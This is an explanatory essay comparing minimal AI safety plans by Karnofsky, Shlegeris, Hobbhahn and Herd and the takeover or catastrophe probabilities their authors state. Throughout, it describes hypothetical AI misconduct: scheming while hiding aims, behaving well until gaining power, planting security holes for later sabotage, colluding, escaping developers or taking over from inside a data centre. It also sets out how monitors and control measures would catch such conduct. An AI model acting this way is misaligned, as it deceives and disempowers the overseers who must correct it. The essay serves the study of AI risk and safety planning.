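# Catastrophe risk estimates given by authors of minimal AI safety plans

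## What is a minimal AI safety plan, and which probabilities do its authors state?

A minimal AI safety plan is a plan for lowering the risk from advanced AI when developers move fast and spend little on safety. Its author usually thinks the risk would still be unacceptable if developers followed the plan, and does not claim otherwise. Most such plans focus on the danger that AI systems could develop goals their makers did not intend and act on them. Work on preventing this is called alignment. Since 2022, a handful of researchers outside the large AI companies have written minimal plans, and some have said how likely a disaster would be even if a company carried out the whole plan.

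Marius Hobbhahn leads Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for deceptive behaviour. In *What's the short timeline plan?* (2025), he imagined a company coming to him, fully convinced that it would build human-level AI by 2027 and willing to carry out his plan if it caused no more than three months' delay. His own median forecast was that an AI able to replace a top researcher at an AI company would arrive in 2027, with between ten thousand and a million automated researchers at work a year later. Expecting AI of this kind within a few years is usually called having short timelines. He thought that even readers who did not share his median should give the scenario more than a 10% chance, and that this was enough to make a plan necessary.

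Hobbhahn's other assumptions are deliberately pessimistic. Alignment research produces no breakthrough, so the company works with improved versions of its existing tools. Governments sign no major treaty and pass no big new law, and nobody is willing to stop racing. Under those conditions, he asks for two things at minimum. The company must prevent thieves from stealing its model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and prevent the model from copying them elsewhere. The first AI system that greatly speeds up research must also not be scheming successfully, that is, pursuing its real aims while hiding them from its overseers.

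The second requirement matters because the company then uses that system to do roughly a century of safety research in under a year, and relies on the results to make the next system safe. The handoff is the point at which AI systems take over the work of developing and aligning their successors. If the system handing over this work is already working against its makers, most of the later precautions will do little good. Hobbhahn compared his whole list to asking whether a car could at least have brakes, before discussing airbags or crumple zones.

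A reader objected in the comments on *What's the short timeline plan?* that this leaves out governments, including any work to make the US government more likely to step in or to do something useful once it had, though the reader granted that the assumption was plausible. In *Seth Herd's Shortform*, a collection of short posts, Herd drew a different lesson from the replies. He wrote that people had offered fairly complete plans for control (limiting the damage a possibly hostile AI can do) and interpretability (reading what goes on inside a model). He saw these only as backups for alignment, and thought nobody had a complete plan for reaching an aligned system.

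Minimal plans mostly treat political will, meaning how much governments and companies will give up to lower the risk, as fixed. Charbel-Raphaël Segerie (2026), in *The current bottleneck is political will*, criticises planners for this because advocates could raise it. He runs CeSIA, a French think tank that does such advocacy, and tells readers to discount his view accordingly. Still, he has decent evidence that political will is low. SaferAI rates Anthropic, the highest-scoring company, at 35%, while a company that adopted every best practice found in the industry would score 59%. At least one competitor already takes each of the measures that make up the difference, so ignorance of what to do can't explain it.

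Segerie also quotes Buck Shlegeris, who heads Redwood Research, a nonprofit that works on keeping untrusted AI systems under control. Five years ago, Shlegeris thought the problem needed deep new insights. He now thinks about 40 known measures, none of them very hard, would probably remove most of it, but he has become far more pessimistic about how many of these measures companies have the time or appetite to adopt. Anyone who holds both views has a good reason to rank the measures and push for the easiest first.

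### Planning for a company called Magma

Minimal safety plans are a few years older than Hobbhahn's question. Holden Karnofsky worked out the method in 2022, when he helped run Open Philanthropy, a large grantmaker since renamed Coefficient Giving. His *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2016) had already discussed "transformative AI", roughly AI that changes society at least as much as industrialisation did. Planning for such AI was hard because it might be decades away, and an action that helps if it arrives one way can do harm if it arrives another way. So Karnofsky asked the easier question of what people should do if transformative AI came very soon, in a world otherwise much like the present one. He called this nearcasting, after the "nowcasts" that estimate who would win an election held today.

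Karnofsky's story is about a company called Magma, which he borrowed from an analysis by Ajeya Cotra, another researcher on AI risk. Magma has good reason to believe it can build transformative AI within a year. It trains its systems by trial and error on many kinds of task, with people rewarding the behaviour they like, and it can't see much of what goes on inside the systems. It also has lead time, meaning a head start over competitors that it can use to work on safety. Karnofsky gave Magma 6 to 24 months before a less careful competitor would deploy something similar. Hobbhahn, writing a little over two years later, imagined a company that would give up at most three months of its lead for safety.

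If Magma deploys its AI, the system may turn out to have unintended goals and take control once it finds a way to. But if Magma holds back, someone less cautious may deploy a similar system, with the same result. Karnofsky called these action risk and inaction risk, and he thought Magma should try to lower both together, for instance by using its AI to speed up alignment research, strengthen the world's computer security or help governments enforce limits on other developers. Because holding back is also risky, "just don't build it" rarely appears in a minimal plan, even when the author would prefer that option. Herd would shut everything down if it were up to him, but he sees no way to get all of humanity to agree.

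Karnofsky expected any exercise of this sort to look silly in some respects in hindsight. In particular, he thought reality would probably differ from his story's sudden jump from a nearly ordinary world to transformative AI. He went ahead partly because the worlds in which AI arrives soonest also leave the least time to think. That is a reasonable defence of the method for planning, but it helps less with forecasting, because any probability given for Magma's story is conditional on everything the story assumes, including a company that takes the danger seriously and has months to spare.

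Shlegeris used the Magma setup in a talk in early 2023. He described his job as making a period of one or two years go well. By the end of it, he said, the economy might be doubling every month and events would be beyond his control. When he published the talk, he added that "this is not the plan that humanity deserves" and that he had been far too relaxed about the danger.

### Takeover, catastrophe and extinction

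AI takeover means that AI systems gain control over humanity's future against human wishes, whether or not people die. Extinction means that no people are left, whatever the cause. Catastrophe covers a wider range of disasters, which varies by writer and can include extinction, deliberate misuse of AI by people, and war.

The probabilities of takeover, extinction and catastrophe don't convert directly into one another. AI systems might take over and keep people alive. Extinction could also happen without a takeover, if a terrorist used an obedient AI to design a pathogen that killed everyone. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a forecaster puts takeover at 20% and thinks everyone dies in half of those cases. She adds 2% for extinction through human misuse and 8% for a great war or some other disaster that people survive, with no overlap between these cases. She can truthfully answer 20%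 for takeover, 12% for extinction or 30% for catastrophe, and three people who each quoted a different answer would seem to disagree badly.

The difference also appears outside forecasting. Segerie's group searched 1,534 submissions to a United Nations consultation on AI. About 7% raised loss-of-control worries, but only around ten submissions, under 1%, described them in terms of extinction, permanent human disempowerment or an AI beyond all control. A count of concern about AI risk would therefore change by a factor of ten depending on which of the two it included.

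Herd modelled the brain for two decades before he moved to alignment, and he is now a research fellow at the Astera Institute. His best-known figure is a "p(doom)" in "the 50% range", which he gives on his profile page. P(doom) is slang for a person's probability that AI ends very badly, and it has no agreed definition. Herd ties his to the long-term survival of the human species, which makes it close to an extinction estimate. Comparing it with someone else's takeover estimate therefore wouldn't show which of the two people is more optimistic.

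### The plan followed, the plan ignored, and everything together

Even when two authors mean the same outcome, one may give the probability of takeover if a stated plan or level of effort comes about (a conditional estimate), while the other gives the probability across all the ways events might go (an overall estimate).

For example, suppose that nine in ten drivers wear a seat belt, and that the chance of eventually dying in a crash is 1% for those who do and 3% for those who don't. The chance across all drivers is then 0.9 × 1% + 0.1 × 3%, or 1.2%. Quoting the 1% figure as though it applied to all drivers would understate the risk.

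For a safety plan the same sum reads:

overall risk = (chance the plan is followed × risk if it is) + (chance it is not × risk if it is not)

Say an author thinks takeover has a 10% chance if companies follow her plan and 40% if they don't, and gives them a 20% chance of following it. Her overall estimate is 0.2 × 10% + 0.8 × 40% = 34%. The 10% is the residual risk, the probability of takeover if the plan is followed. The risk reduction is the difference between her estimates with and without the plan, here 30 percentage points, or 75% of the higher estimate. A reader who sees the 10% in one place and the 34% in another might wrongly think she had changed her mind.

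The risk if the plan is not followed is the hardest of these numbers to pin down, because there are many ways not to follow a plan. A company might do less, or governments might do much more. Nobody can work out the risk reduction unless the author says which alternative she has in mind. Even then, the plan may not explain the whole gap between two conditional estimates, because a company that adopts a safety plan probably has more cautious leaders than one that doesn't. Similarly, people who wear seat belts probably also drive more carefully, so the belts don't explain the whole gap between 1% and 3%.

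The authors state risk in different ways, if at all. In 2023, Shlegeris estimated a 10–20% residual risk of takeover if companies follow a plan like his and deploy transformative AI within ten years. He thought something riskier was likely to happen, so this figure can't be used as his overall estimate. Karnofsky's *Success without dignity* (2023) gives a conditional estimate in words, a "nontrivial" chance of avoiding takeover even if the research communities working on the problem hardly grew in size or influence. Hobbhahn gave no risk figure for his plan, and wrote that a better version would, among other things, state the expected risk explicitly. Ryan Greenblatt, Shlegeris's colleague at Redwood Research, gives the most detailed estimates. According to Segerie, he estimates takeover risk separately for each of several levels of effort, from Plan D, roughly today's level, up to Plan A,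 an enforced international agreement.

### What "independent" covers

These authors are independent in the sense that none of them worked for a frontier AI company when they wrote, but some had ties to one. Karnofsky disclosed in 2023 that his wife was co-founder and president of Anthropic and owned significant equity in both Anthropic and OpenAI, and he joined Anthropic in 2025. Greenblatt led experiments on Anthropic's model Claude in a joint project between Redwood and Anthropic. Apollo Research has tested models for OpenAI before their release. Such ties could bias an estimate in either direction. They also give researchers a closer view of how much safety work companies do, which is one of the main inputs in a minimal plan.

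Josh Clymer, then at Redwood Research, wrote his own plan in early 2025. The AI Futures Project is a research group led by Daniel Kokotajlo, whom Semafor describes as a former OpenAI researcher. Its latest scenario, *AI 2040* (2026), is the reverse of a minimal plan. The American and Chinese governments act decisively and delay superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability, from 2030 to 2040. The group presents this as a recommendation, not a prediction, and it is useful mainly as a high-effort extreme to compare with the minimal plans.

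The authors are also not independent of each other. Toby Tremlett (2026), opening a forum thread on *AI 2040*, lists Greenblatt among the scenario's six authors. Hobbhahn thanks Greenblatt, Shlegeris and Clymer for comments on his plan. Shlegeris said that his talk drew heavily on Karnofsky's writing, and credited conversations with Cotra and Greenblatt. Agreement between their estimates is therefore weaker evidence than agreement between strangers would be.

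## What level of risk did the plans of 2022 and 2023 leave in place?

Karnofsky at first put only very wide bounds on the risk. In August 2022, he published *How might we align transformative AI if it's developed very soon?*, which lists many things his fictional company Magma could do to make its AI safe. At the end, he asked whether civilisation would survive, and wrote that he had little sympathy for anyone who put the odds of takeover in this story under 10% or over 90%.

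He took a middle position because he saw reasons for both hope and worry. Only a few companies led the field, and he saw a solid hope that all of them would invest heavily in safety and accept long delays. But one incautious company could leave everyone in a very bad position, and even careful companies could fail if their AI systems became far more capable than their supervisors. Between these extremes, he thought a lot would depend on using AI systems to find faults in each other's work. This could fail if the systems colluded, or if people couldn't tell which of two disagreeing systems was right. He also declined to say what probability he meant by an AI being "very unlikely" to cause a catastrophe, since readers differ widely about the default odds and about what odds would be good enough.

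By November 2023, Shlegeris, Karnofsky and Herd had each given more definite figures. These are the starting point for later estimates and should not be read as their current views. Shlegeris's example of an advanced AI system was Bing's chatbot, which was then new.

### Shlegeris's plan

Shlegeris gave his talk in early 2023 and published it that June as *The current alignment plan, and how we might improve it*. He began by describing what a company would probably do if it only wanted to make money. It would first train a model on cheap data that teaches it a lot about the world, such as text from the internet, and then train it on the work it is meant to do, with people marking the answers they like.

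He saw two ways this could end in a takeover. The model may have information about the results of its actions that the people marking it lack, so they can end up rewarding it for misleading them. Or the marking may be accurate, and the model may behave well only until it has real power. Karnofsky had named this second possibility the King Lear problem, after the king who gave his kingdom to the two daughters who flattered him and was then betrayed by them.

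Shlegeris proposed fairly obvious remedies. He said people should use the AI systems they already have to help check new ones. To deal with the Lear problem, the company should stage fake opportunities to seize power and watch what the model does, as Lear could have told his daughters they were in charge and waited a week before handing anything over. The company should also keep its AI away from decisions where a mistake would be catastrophic, even if this costs money.

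Another measure was to train the AI to report takeover attempts, including its own. AI would probably write much of the code that runs the company's data centres, so it could leave security holes there to use later. The company would therefore plant subtle holes in AI-written code and train the model to point them out. To get away with real sabotage, the model would have to keep quiet every time it came across a hole it had left earlier, and Shlegeris thought it would struggle to coordinate with itself that well.

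He assumed that Magma had resources to spare for all this. It could use less capable models than it was able to build, or train them to imitate answers written by people instead of rewarding them for answers people liked. Imitation does less to encourage lying, but it also brings out less of the model's knowledge. He didn't count on reading the model's internal workings, because he thought that research was not yet useful to anyone who had to align a powerful AI the next day.

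None of these measures was guaranteed to work. In theory, it is easier to spot a fake opportunity than to construct a convincing one, so a capable enough model should be able to tell which opportunities are fake. Shlegeris didn't require the models to be well disposed towards people. He compared the company to a dictator, who can stay in power for years among people who hate him by making it hard for any of them to organise a coup. The company would only have to keep control until its AI had done enough work to solve the underlying problem.

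He estimated that this work would take a trillion person-years, to be done in about a year, and said this would require 12 times the current workforce. With the six billion workers he was counting, it would require about 170 times. The error doesn't affect his argument much, but it indicates how rough the numbers in the talk were. He also put his overall "P-doom" at about 25% and said it fluctuated wildly from day to day.

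His 10–20% estimate for companies that follow such a plan came a few months later, in a preface to the published version.

### "Totally unacceptable"

In the rest of the preface, Shlegeris disavowed the tone of his talk. He now thought it "totally unacceptable" for companies to unilaterally impose a 10–20% risk of takeover on the world, whether judged by concern for the far future or by ordinary common sense. He thought the benefits of advanced AI could be massive, but that getting them a decade sooner didn't justify that much risk. His plan made sense only for developers already in a desperate situation, and in nearly all such cases he wanted them to put a lot of effort into finding an alternative to deployment.

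He also explained how he had lost sight of this. His own estimate of existential risk from AI had once been much higher, so 10–20% felt low to him. He often argued with people who were even more pessimistic, and had fallen into the habit of defending a plan's chances of success. Conversations with Greenblatt and Beth Barnes changed his mind. Barnes was working on safety standards for AI companies, and plans like his were probably not robust enough to meet the ones she wanted.

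His view of his job had also contributed. He did technical research to help developers make the best of whatever situation they were in, and left it to others to prevent the bad situations. That is a sensible way to divide the work, but someone who takes the situation as given can easily start to treat the lowest achievable risk as a good level of risk.

In the preface, he suggested that people worried about takeover should perhaps aim for enough coordination to bring the overall risk down to 1%, instead of settling for about 10%. He named two main levers:

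- Companies could go slower at the end. Much of the danger comes from putting very powerful AI into important roles before anyone has had time to understand it. He would feel substantially safer if companies automated research and development over a decade instead of going through explosive growth in a single year.
- They could also demand much better arguments that their AI is safe. His plan relied on rough tests of behaviour. Better evidence might come from reading a model's internal workings, or from methods with theoretical grounds for expecting them to work on systems of any strength.

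The 1% is a goal, and Shlegeris didn't say how likely anyone was to reach it. It is also far more demanding than a 1% residual risk, because it has to cover developers who ignore the plan. If careful developers ran a 0.5% risk and careless ones a 40% risk (both figures are made up), the overall risk would stay at 1% only if the careless ones had about a 1.3% chance of setting the outcome. A very good plan that most companies followed would not be enough, so it makes sense that he discussed coordination here as well as better techniques.

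He published his plan anyway because he thought something even riskier was likely to happen, so it was worth some effort to get developers to follow a plan at least as good as his, even while others tried to give them a better one. Earlier in the talk, he had said he was uncomfortable assuming that companies would handle alignment sensibly. He found it quite plausible that a takeover would happen because the people in charge had barely tried to prevent it, and his 10–20% estimate doesn't cover that case.

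### Karnofsky's playbook

On 6 June 2023, a day before Shlegeris's preface appeared, Karnofsky published *A Playbook for AI Risk Reduction (focused on misaligned AI)*. He preferred "playbook" because "plan" suggested to him that people would almost certainly fail unless they hit several specific goals, as with starting a company, and he didn't think AI risk was like that.

Holden Karnofsky later repeated his claim from *Success without dignity* that there is a "nontrivial" chance of avoiding takeover even if safety work hardly grows and produces no great surprises. He had defined "nontrivial" in a footnote to the earlier piece as "Like >10%", so the claim allows a takeover risk of almost 90% in that case. In both pieces he warned readers not to relax.

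In *Success without dignity*, Karnofsky discussed three common reasons for expecting alignment to be very hard, and he considered each plausible but less than 50% likely. AI systems might become much more powerful than their supervisors before anyone has aligned a roughly human-level system. It might be hard to get even human-level ability without also getting unintended ambitious goals. Or attack might be so much easier than defence that a few misaligned AIs could cause a catastrophe even when many aligned ones opposed them.

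Someone can think each of the three problems is probably not real and still think takeover is likely. For example, if each had an independent 45% chance of being real, and any one of them would be fatal, the chance of escaping all three would be 0.55 × 0.55 × 0.55, or about 17%. Karnofsky didn't do this calculation, and he didn't think any of the problems was certain to be fatal.

Most of the playbook is about four kinds of work that could improve the odds. For each, Karnofsky asked what a small success would do, and whether a large success could put the world in a good position even if the other three were going badly.

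With modest progress in alignment research, people might judge an AI's work accurately enough that it gains little by deceiving them. Researchers might also catch a model that seemed to have become well behaved but was secretly looking for chances to misbehave, and even one convincing case could help persuade governments. The biggest gain would come from a method that takes few extra resources and still works on systems far beyond human ability, because aligned AIs might then heavily outnumber misaligned ones. He thought this was unlikely to happen soon.

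A small success in standards and monitoring could be a loose, voluntary standard. If a model seemed able to copy itself and survive without its makers, a participating company couldn't deploy it, or train significantly larger ones, without strong assurances of security and alignment. Companies could find ways around the standard, but those that refused to join might have more trouble attracting staff and customers. In the more ambitious version, governments turn the standard into law and hire the people who developed it. The United States then enforces it abroad, if necessary with sanctions or cyberattacks.

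Karnofsky cited a warning from Carl Shulman, one of the people whose ideas he relied on most. Shulman assumed that the effective computing power behind AI grows at least fourfold each year. A developer with a sixteenth of the leader's resources could then create the same danger within two years. So rules that most developers obey may delay the danger by only months. That delay is still worth having if somebody uses it to get alignment working.

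If an AI company stayed moderately competitive and cared much more about alignment than its rivals, it could pay for safety work and develop practices for others to copy. With a lead of several months, it could use its first human-level systems for a huge amount of alignment research. Karnofsky called helping AI companies the trickiest item on his list, with the greatest potential to do harm, because he saw no failsafe way to tell whether a company's leaders deserve trust. His wife has a position at Anthropic, so readers may want to treat this part of the playbook with extra care.

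He thought a handful of very good security people could make stealing a powerful AI system difficult and unreliable, even for a state. If a theft took months, the careful developer might have the time it needs. He said little about a large success in information security, apart from the somewhat far-fetched idea of an environment secure enough to hold misaligned AIs that are significantly more capable than people.

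He gave no figure for how much any of this would lower the risk. Readers can learn from the playbook which efforts he thought would help, but not whether all four together would cut the chance of takeover from 80% to 70% or from 50% to 5%.

### Herd's cheap plans

In November 2023, Herd published *We have promising alignment plans with low taxes*. An alignment "tax" is the money, time or performance a developer loses by making its AI safe. Herd hoped that if the tax was low enough, most developers would accept it voluntarily, and people might survive without having to coordinate.

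He took one of his two plans from Steve Byrnes, who researches brain-like AI. The plan applies to systems that learn by trial and error and have a critic, a component that steers the system by scoring actions or situations. The developer gets the system to think about human flourishing, freezes the system, and strengthens the connections between the critic and whichever internal units are active at that moment. The system should then place a high value on human flourishing, at least as it understands the idea.

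The other plan, Herd's own, applies to agents that run on language models. The developer states the agent's goals in ordinary language and designs the agent so that the prompts it writes for itself lead it to pursue them. Reviews inside and outside the system check the agent's plans, for instance by asking fresh copies of the model whether a plan looks safe.

In both cases the developer relies on the AI's own knowledge to define what it should aim for. The developer therefore has to pause training once the system understands people and the world reasonably well, but before it is capable enough to escape. Herd thought this was achievable because large neural networks improve fairly predictably during training.

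He called the plans promising because he hadn't found a compelling argument that they would fail. He also wrote that they had received very little attention, so the lack of published objections is weak evidence that they would work. One of his own objections was that the plans would mainly produce a loose initial alignment, and he didn't know whether it would last in a system that kept learning and modifying itself. He also objected that language models sometimes start acting as hostile characters and may not report their own reasoning accurately.

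Even if the plans were as promising as he thought, Herd put his p(doom) in "the vague 50% range". He saw several remaining problems, most of which a better technique would do little to solve. Developers might implement the techniques sloppily, run their projects badly or choose the wrong goals, and a world with several competing AI powers might end in a disastrous conflict.

He also hesitated to publish, because a promising but untested plan gives people an excuse to push ahead at full speed, which could end in disaster if the plan doesn't work well enough. But he thought it was important to be honest, especially with people he hoped to cooperate with. He also thought the potential benefit was worth the risk, since effective plans that need few resources would reduce the need for coordination that may be impossible to get.

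This explains why he published, but it does little to prevent the problem he was worried about. A company in a hurry could quote his optimism about the plans and leave out the 50%. Shlegeris's preface guards against this slightly better, because he attached the 10–20% to the plan itself and called that risk unacceptable.

### What the figures are conditional on

| Author and date | Figure | Outcome | Condition |
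|---|---|---|---|
| Karnofsky, August 2022 | Rejects anything under 10% or over 90% | Takeover | A company like Magma can build transformative AI within a year and has some lead time |
| Shlegeris, early 2023 | About 25% | "P-doom", which he did not define | None (an overall estimate) |
| Shlegeris, June 2023 | 10–20% | Takeover | Companies follow a plan like his and deploy transformative AI within ten years |
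| Shlegeris, June 2023 | 1% | Takeover | None (a goal for the overall risk) |
| Karnofsky, June 2023 | Below about 90% | Takeover | Safety work hardly grows and produces no great surprises |
| Herd, November 2023 | Around 50% | P(doom), which he ties to human survival | Two cheap plans are as promising as he thought, whether or not anyone uses them |

Shlegeris and Karnofsky at least had similar work in mind. *Nobody's on the ball on AGI alignment*, an essay critical of the state of the field, treats Karnofsky's nearcasts and Shlegeris's talk as versions of one approach, in which developers improve existing methods as they go and use early AI systems to help. It calls this probably the closest thing to a plausible plan.

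Shlegeris estimated how much risk remains when companies make a serious effort, whereas Karnofsky put a lower limit on the chance of success if the people most worried about AI make little extra effort. The 10% in Karnofsky's footnote is therefore a chance of avoiding takeover, not a chance of takeover like the 10% in Shlegeris's range.

Herd's 50% is more fairly compared with the 25% from Shlegeris's talk, which also covered all the ways events might go, than with Shlegeris's 10–20%. Herd was allowing for developers who ignore his plans or carry them out badly, so his higher figure doesn't mean he thought alignment was several times harder. His estimate is still twice the 25% from the talk, but some of that gap may come from the definition of "doom", which Shlegeris didn't give.

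## What do the plans of early 2025 say about the risk that remains?

Neither Hobbhahn nor Shlegeris stated a probability of takeover in the plans they published in January 2025. Hobbhahn gave no risk figures. Shlegeris gave two, both limits on the chance that an AI escapes from its developer, and he thought developers probably wouldn't hold themselves to them. Otherwise, both described the risk in words such as "very likely" and "substantially", and commenters questioned whether those words were justified.

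### Hobbhahn's two layers

Hobbhahn divided the measures in *What's the short timeline plan?* into two layers. He considered the Layer 1 measures absolutely required and wrote that any plan without them would very likely end catastrophically. He thought the Layer 2 measures would also reduce the risk substantially, but gave them lower priority. He left out three further layers that he had in mind for a really good plan.

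Most of Layer 1 depends on being able to read a model's chain of thought, the text it writes while working through a problem. Hobbhahn wanted companies to keep this text readable and make sure it reflects the real reasons for what the model does. He thought this was worth paying twice as much for ordinary uses and up to five times as much where the stakes are high.

If companies manage this, their main defence is to monitor the model's reasoning and actions in great detail. A smaller, faster model can read everything the main one writes and flag signs of scheming or power-seeking. Simple probes can look for the same signs in the model's internal activity, and they need so little computation that a company could run thousands of them with almost no extra computing power. Hobbhahn thought nobody had tried very hard to make such monitors work in practice.

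If the model's reasoning becomes unreadable, the main defence is control, which starts from the assumption that the model is scheming and that its text won't reveal it. Hobbhahn wanted the companies to do about a hundred times as much control work as Redwood was doing, and to do it on their best models. Whether the main defence was control or reading the model's reasoning, he wanted the other as a backup.

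Layer 1 also includes security, tests of whether the defences work, and a much better understanding of scheming. He suggested searching 100 million real responses for signs of scheming. He also wanted to know when punishing a model for scheming makes it scheme less and when it only teaches the model to hide its scheming better.

Layer 2 of Hobbhahn's plan includes improvements to current training methods, continued research on the inner workings of models, more openness about companies' plans, and a safety-first culture. He thought such a culture existed in the military, if anywhere, and that companies probably couldn't develop one in time. He also admitted that his assumptions were inconsistent, because a company that refuses to wait more than three months might also refuse to pay extra for readable reasoning. So even the company in his scenario might follow only part of the plan.

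Hobbhahn hoped other people would write better plans and suggested a prize for the best one. Clymer's *Planning for Extreme AI Risks*, published on 29 January 2025, links to Hobbhahn's post. So does the announcement of a contest for better safety plans that July.

### Is every measure in Layer 1 essential?

Taken literally, Hobbhahn's wording about Layer 1 means that catastrophe is very likely if a company keeps its AI's reasoning readable and faithful and monitors it, but uses no other form of control as a backup. One commenter on his post read it this way and found it hard to see how anyone could consistently believe that without also believing that the full plan would very likely fail.

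Suppose, for illustration, that "very likely" means 90%, so monitoring alone and control alone each fail 90% of the time. Each then prevents catastrophe in 10% of cases. Even if those cases never overlap, the full plan still fails 80% of the time. Hobbhahn could avoid this conclusion only if each measure made the other much more effective.

The argument applies best to measures that guard against the same danger. Good monitoring may not make up for poor security, so a company might need both and be in serious trouble if it lacked one of them. But the commenter also doubted Hobbhahn's claim about security, and thought things could still turn out well without the level of security he asked for, even if only by luck.

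Hobbhahn replied that this was fair. He wrote that it would be more accurate to say that leaving out a measure clearly creates more risk than he is willing to take or thinks humanity should take, and that this acceptable level is significantly lower than a 100% chance of catastrophe.

This turns a forecast into a judgement about how much risk is acceptable. Hobbhahn didn't say what his threshold was, and someone who accepts at most 1% would object to a 3% risk as well as a 60% risk. Shlegeris had already called 10–20% totally unacceptable, so strong language from these authors doesn't imply that they think disaster is more likely than not. Hobbhahn didn't say whether the full plan would bring the risk below his threshold, but he described his suggestions as nowhere near sufficient.

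He proposed an exercise that would produce the missing numbers. Someone would assume a safety budget and a level of risk, work out which measures were feasible, and estimate how much they would lower the risk compared with doing nothing. He thought even basic guesses would be informative, but he didn't offer any.

### What can go wrong if the requirements are met

A company could also meet Hobbhahn's two minimum requirements and still be in danger. The research organisation RAND has defined five levels of security for model weights, and Hobbhahn asked for at least level 4. Another commenter pointed out that the most capable states could probably still steal the weights at level 4 if they made it a top priority. Hobbhahn thought companies probably couldn't implement everything required for level 5 within two or three years.

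Another reader asked how one company's safety research would stop other developers from building a dangerous AI. Nine weeks after OpenAI released o1, the Chinese company DeepSeek had released a roughly comparable model, probably without stealing any weights. If leads are that short, the leading company may have only weeks to protect everyone else after it solves its own alignment problem.

Hobbhahn expected trouble at this later stage too. *Catastrophe through Chaos*, which he published at the end of January, describes how he thought a catastrophe was most likely to happen, if one happened. In this story, current training methods and control work well enough for companies to get a lot of useful work out of transformative AI. The systems regularly scheme in small ways, but companies keep using them because they are so good at coding. Nobody knows how to align superintelligence reliably, however,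 and it arrives six months to three years later.

At least three companies are within six months of each other when transformative AI arrives, and none will pause. Several dangers then become serious at about the same time. Countries may go to war over AI, someone may use it to create a pandemic, a company or government may use it to seize power, or the AI itself may take over.

Only this last outcome is an AI takeover. Hobbhahn gave no probability for any of the outcomes, and he thought it plausible that AI development would go very well instead. He came closest to saying how much risk would remain when he wrote that, if these timelines were right and this was the default bad outcome, there was no time left to reach a world of very low risk, only to reduce the risk along the way.

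### Shlegeris's four levels of care

On 28 January 2025, Shlegeris, in *Ten people on the inside*, distinguished four situations that a safety researcher might have to plan for:

- In the "safety case" regime, developers are so careful that the total risk from AI would be minimal if all of them behaved this way. A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough to use.
- A rushed reasonable developer wants to be careful, but is in such a hurry that it can't carry out measures properly or leave much margin for error.
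- A rushed unreasonable developer is bad at safety measures and unwilling to put much effort into them.
- In an existential war, the people in charge are fighting an enemy and don't care whether they lose to it or to their own AI. Shlegeris thought they should obviously take much bigger risks.

Shlegeris attached numbers only to the safety-case regime. A developer in this regime would want less than a 1% chance that its AIs escape in their first year of deployment, and less than 5% if a model tries fairly hard to get around the safety measures. He thought some developers hoped to do better than this, but that competition would probably prevent companies from holding to such a standard.

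The relationship between the two limits depends on how likely a model is to try hard to escape. If models escape only when they try hard, and there is a 20% chance that they try hard, then a 5% chance of success gives a 1% overall chance of escape. If the chance that they try hard is 40%, the company has to keep the success rate below 2.5% to stay within the overall limit.

### Why an escape threshold is not a takeover probability

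An AI can escape without taking over. In an interview recorded in February 2025, *Buck Shlegeris on controlling AI that wants to take over*, Shlegeris pointed out that an escaped AI starts with no money and almost no computing power, and said he worried more about misaligned AIs inside the company's data centre. Many thousands of copies might already be running there, and they could take over the computers they run on or tamper with the training of their successors without escaping.

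Companies can meet the same limit on escape with very different levels of takeover risk. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a developer just meets the limit with a 1% chance of escape, and that one escape in ten leads to takeover. Escape then adds 0.1 percentage points of takeover risk. If there is also a 3% chance that the AI takes over from inside the company, the total is 3.1%, about three times the escape limit. If that chance is 0.2% instead, the total is 0.3%, well below the limit.

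The limits also cover only one developer and the first year of deployment. If five developers each ran an independent 1% risk of escape every year for three years, the chance of at least one escape would be about 14%. A developer that ignored the standard would raise that chance. The figures are what a careful company would aim for, and Shlegeris did not estimate how likely it would be to succeed.

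### Ten employees and their budget

*Ten people on the inside* is mostly about a rushed unreasonable developer, a company that occasionally talks about AI risk but doesn't take misalignment very seriously. Ten of its employees are really worried about it. Shlegeris thought too many plans assumed a responsible company with a substantial lead. If timelines were short, he considered it pretty likely that at least some of the competing companies would have no more political will than this one.

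He imagined that the company, like many start-ups, lets people go ahead with projects they care about. The ten can introduce safety measures as long as the company finds it easier to tolerate the ten than to fire them. Their measures must use few resources, and he sometimes pictured them having 3% of the company's computing power. The measures must also be very easy for colleagues to follow, because the company will drop any that make their work harder, so he was interested in control methods whose complicated parts stay within one team.

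The ten would use this limited freedom to collect evidence of danger that might persuade others, make escapes and other disasters less likely, and try to align a model so that people could be as comfortable as possible handing work to it. Researchers elsewhere could help by developing methods the team can use immediately. Shlegeris expected far more worried people outside the company than inside it.

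Shlegeris thought that ten such people, if they were careful enough, could "substantially reduce" the danger from their company. He didn't say how high the risk would be with or without them. His earlier estimate of 10–20% doesn't apply here, because it assumed that the company itself followed his plan. Greenblatt later estimated the risk for levels of effort down to his Plan D.

The number of careless companies also affects how much the ten employees would lower the overall risk. Shlegeris considered both a single irresponsible company in the lead and a group of evenly matched companies, some of them irresponsible. If the ten could cut their company's takeover risk from 10% to 5%, they would halve the total risk if theirs were the only company that mattered. With four such companies, each starting with an independent 10% risk, the same cut at one would lower the total only from about 34%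 to 31%.

### Would the company let them do anything useful?

In the comments, readers disagreed about the budget and freedom that Shlegeris assumed the team would have. One of them, Zac, thought Shlegeris far overestimated the influence and resources of such employees.

Someone who had persuaded Shlegeris to use the 3% figure explained where it came from. Ten people would get 1% of the compute if it were divided equally among the company's researchers, who number about 1,000. They might get more because some of their projects, such as monitoring how staff use the company's AI or training a model to give forecasts and advice, would be easy to justify on other grounds.

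Another commenter, Rohin, also started at 1% but lowered the estimate to perhaps 0.3%. Rohin reasoned that safety work of this kind doesn't normally need as much compute as building more capable models, and that the company would presumably find it less useful than its other research. With a well-chosen team, Rohin could imagine a figure closer to 1%. One reader compared 3% with OpenAI's promise to give its Superalignment team 20% of the compute it had secured to date, spread over four years. The reader thought 3% of a company's compute was probably more than that, and doubted that a careless company in a hurry would devote so much to a topic it didn't care about.

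The highest figure is ten times the lowest, but Rohin didn't think this mattered much, because a team could do useful safety work with 0.3%. Rohin mainly objected that there are "approximately zero" useful measures that don't make anyone's work harder. Even asking colleagues for information takes up their time, and information spreads poorly in any fast-moving organisation with more than a thousand people. Rohin's experience was at Google, and someone argued in reply that Google's systems are more complicated than most and that the ten would mainly work on AI used inside the company.

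Rohin allowed one likely exception: the team could check records of what the company's AIs had done internally. This would add some work, but probably not much, and the team could combine it with analyses the company wanted anyway. The checks might reveal a slow attempt to sabotage research, but they would be much less useful against an AI that could do irreversible damage before anyone read the records.

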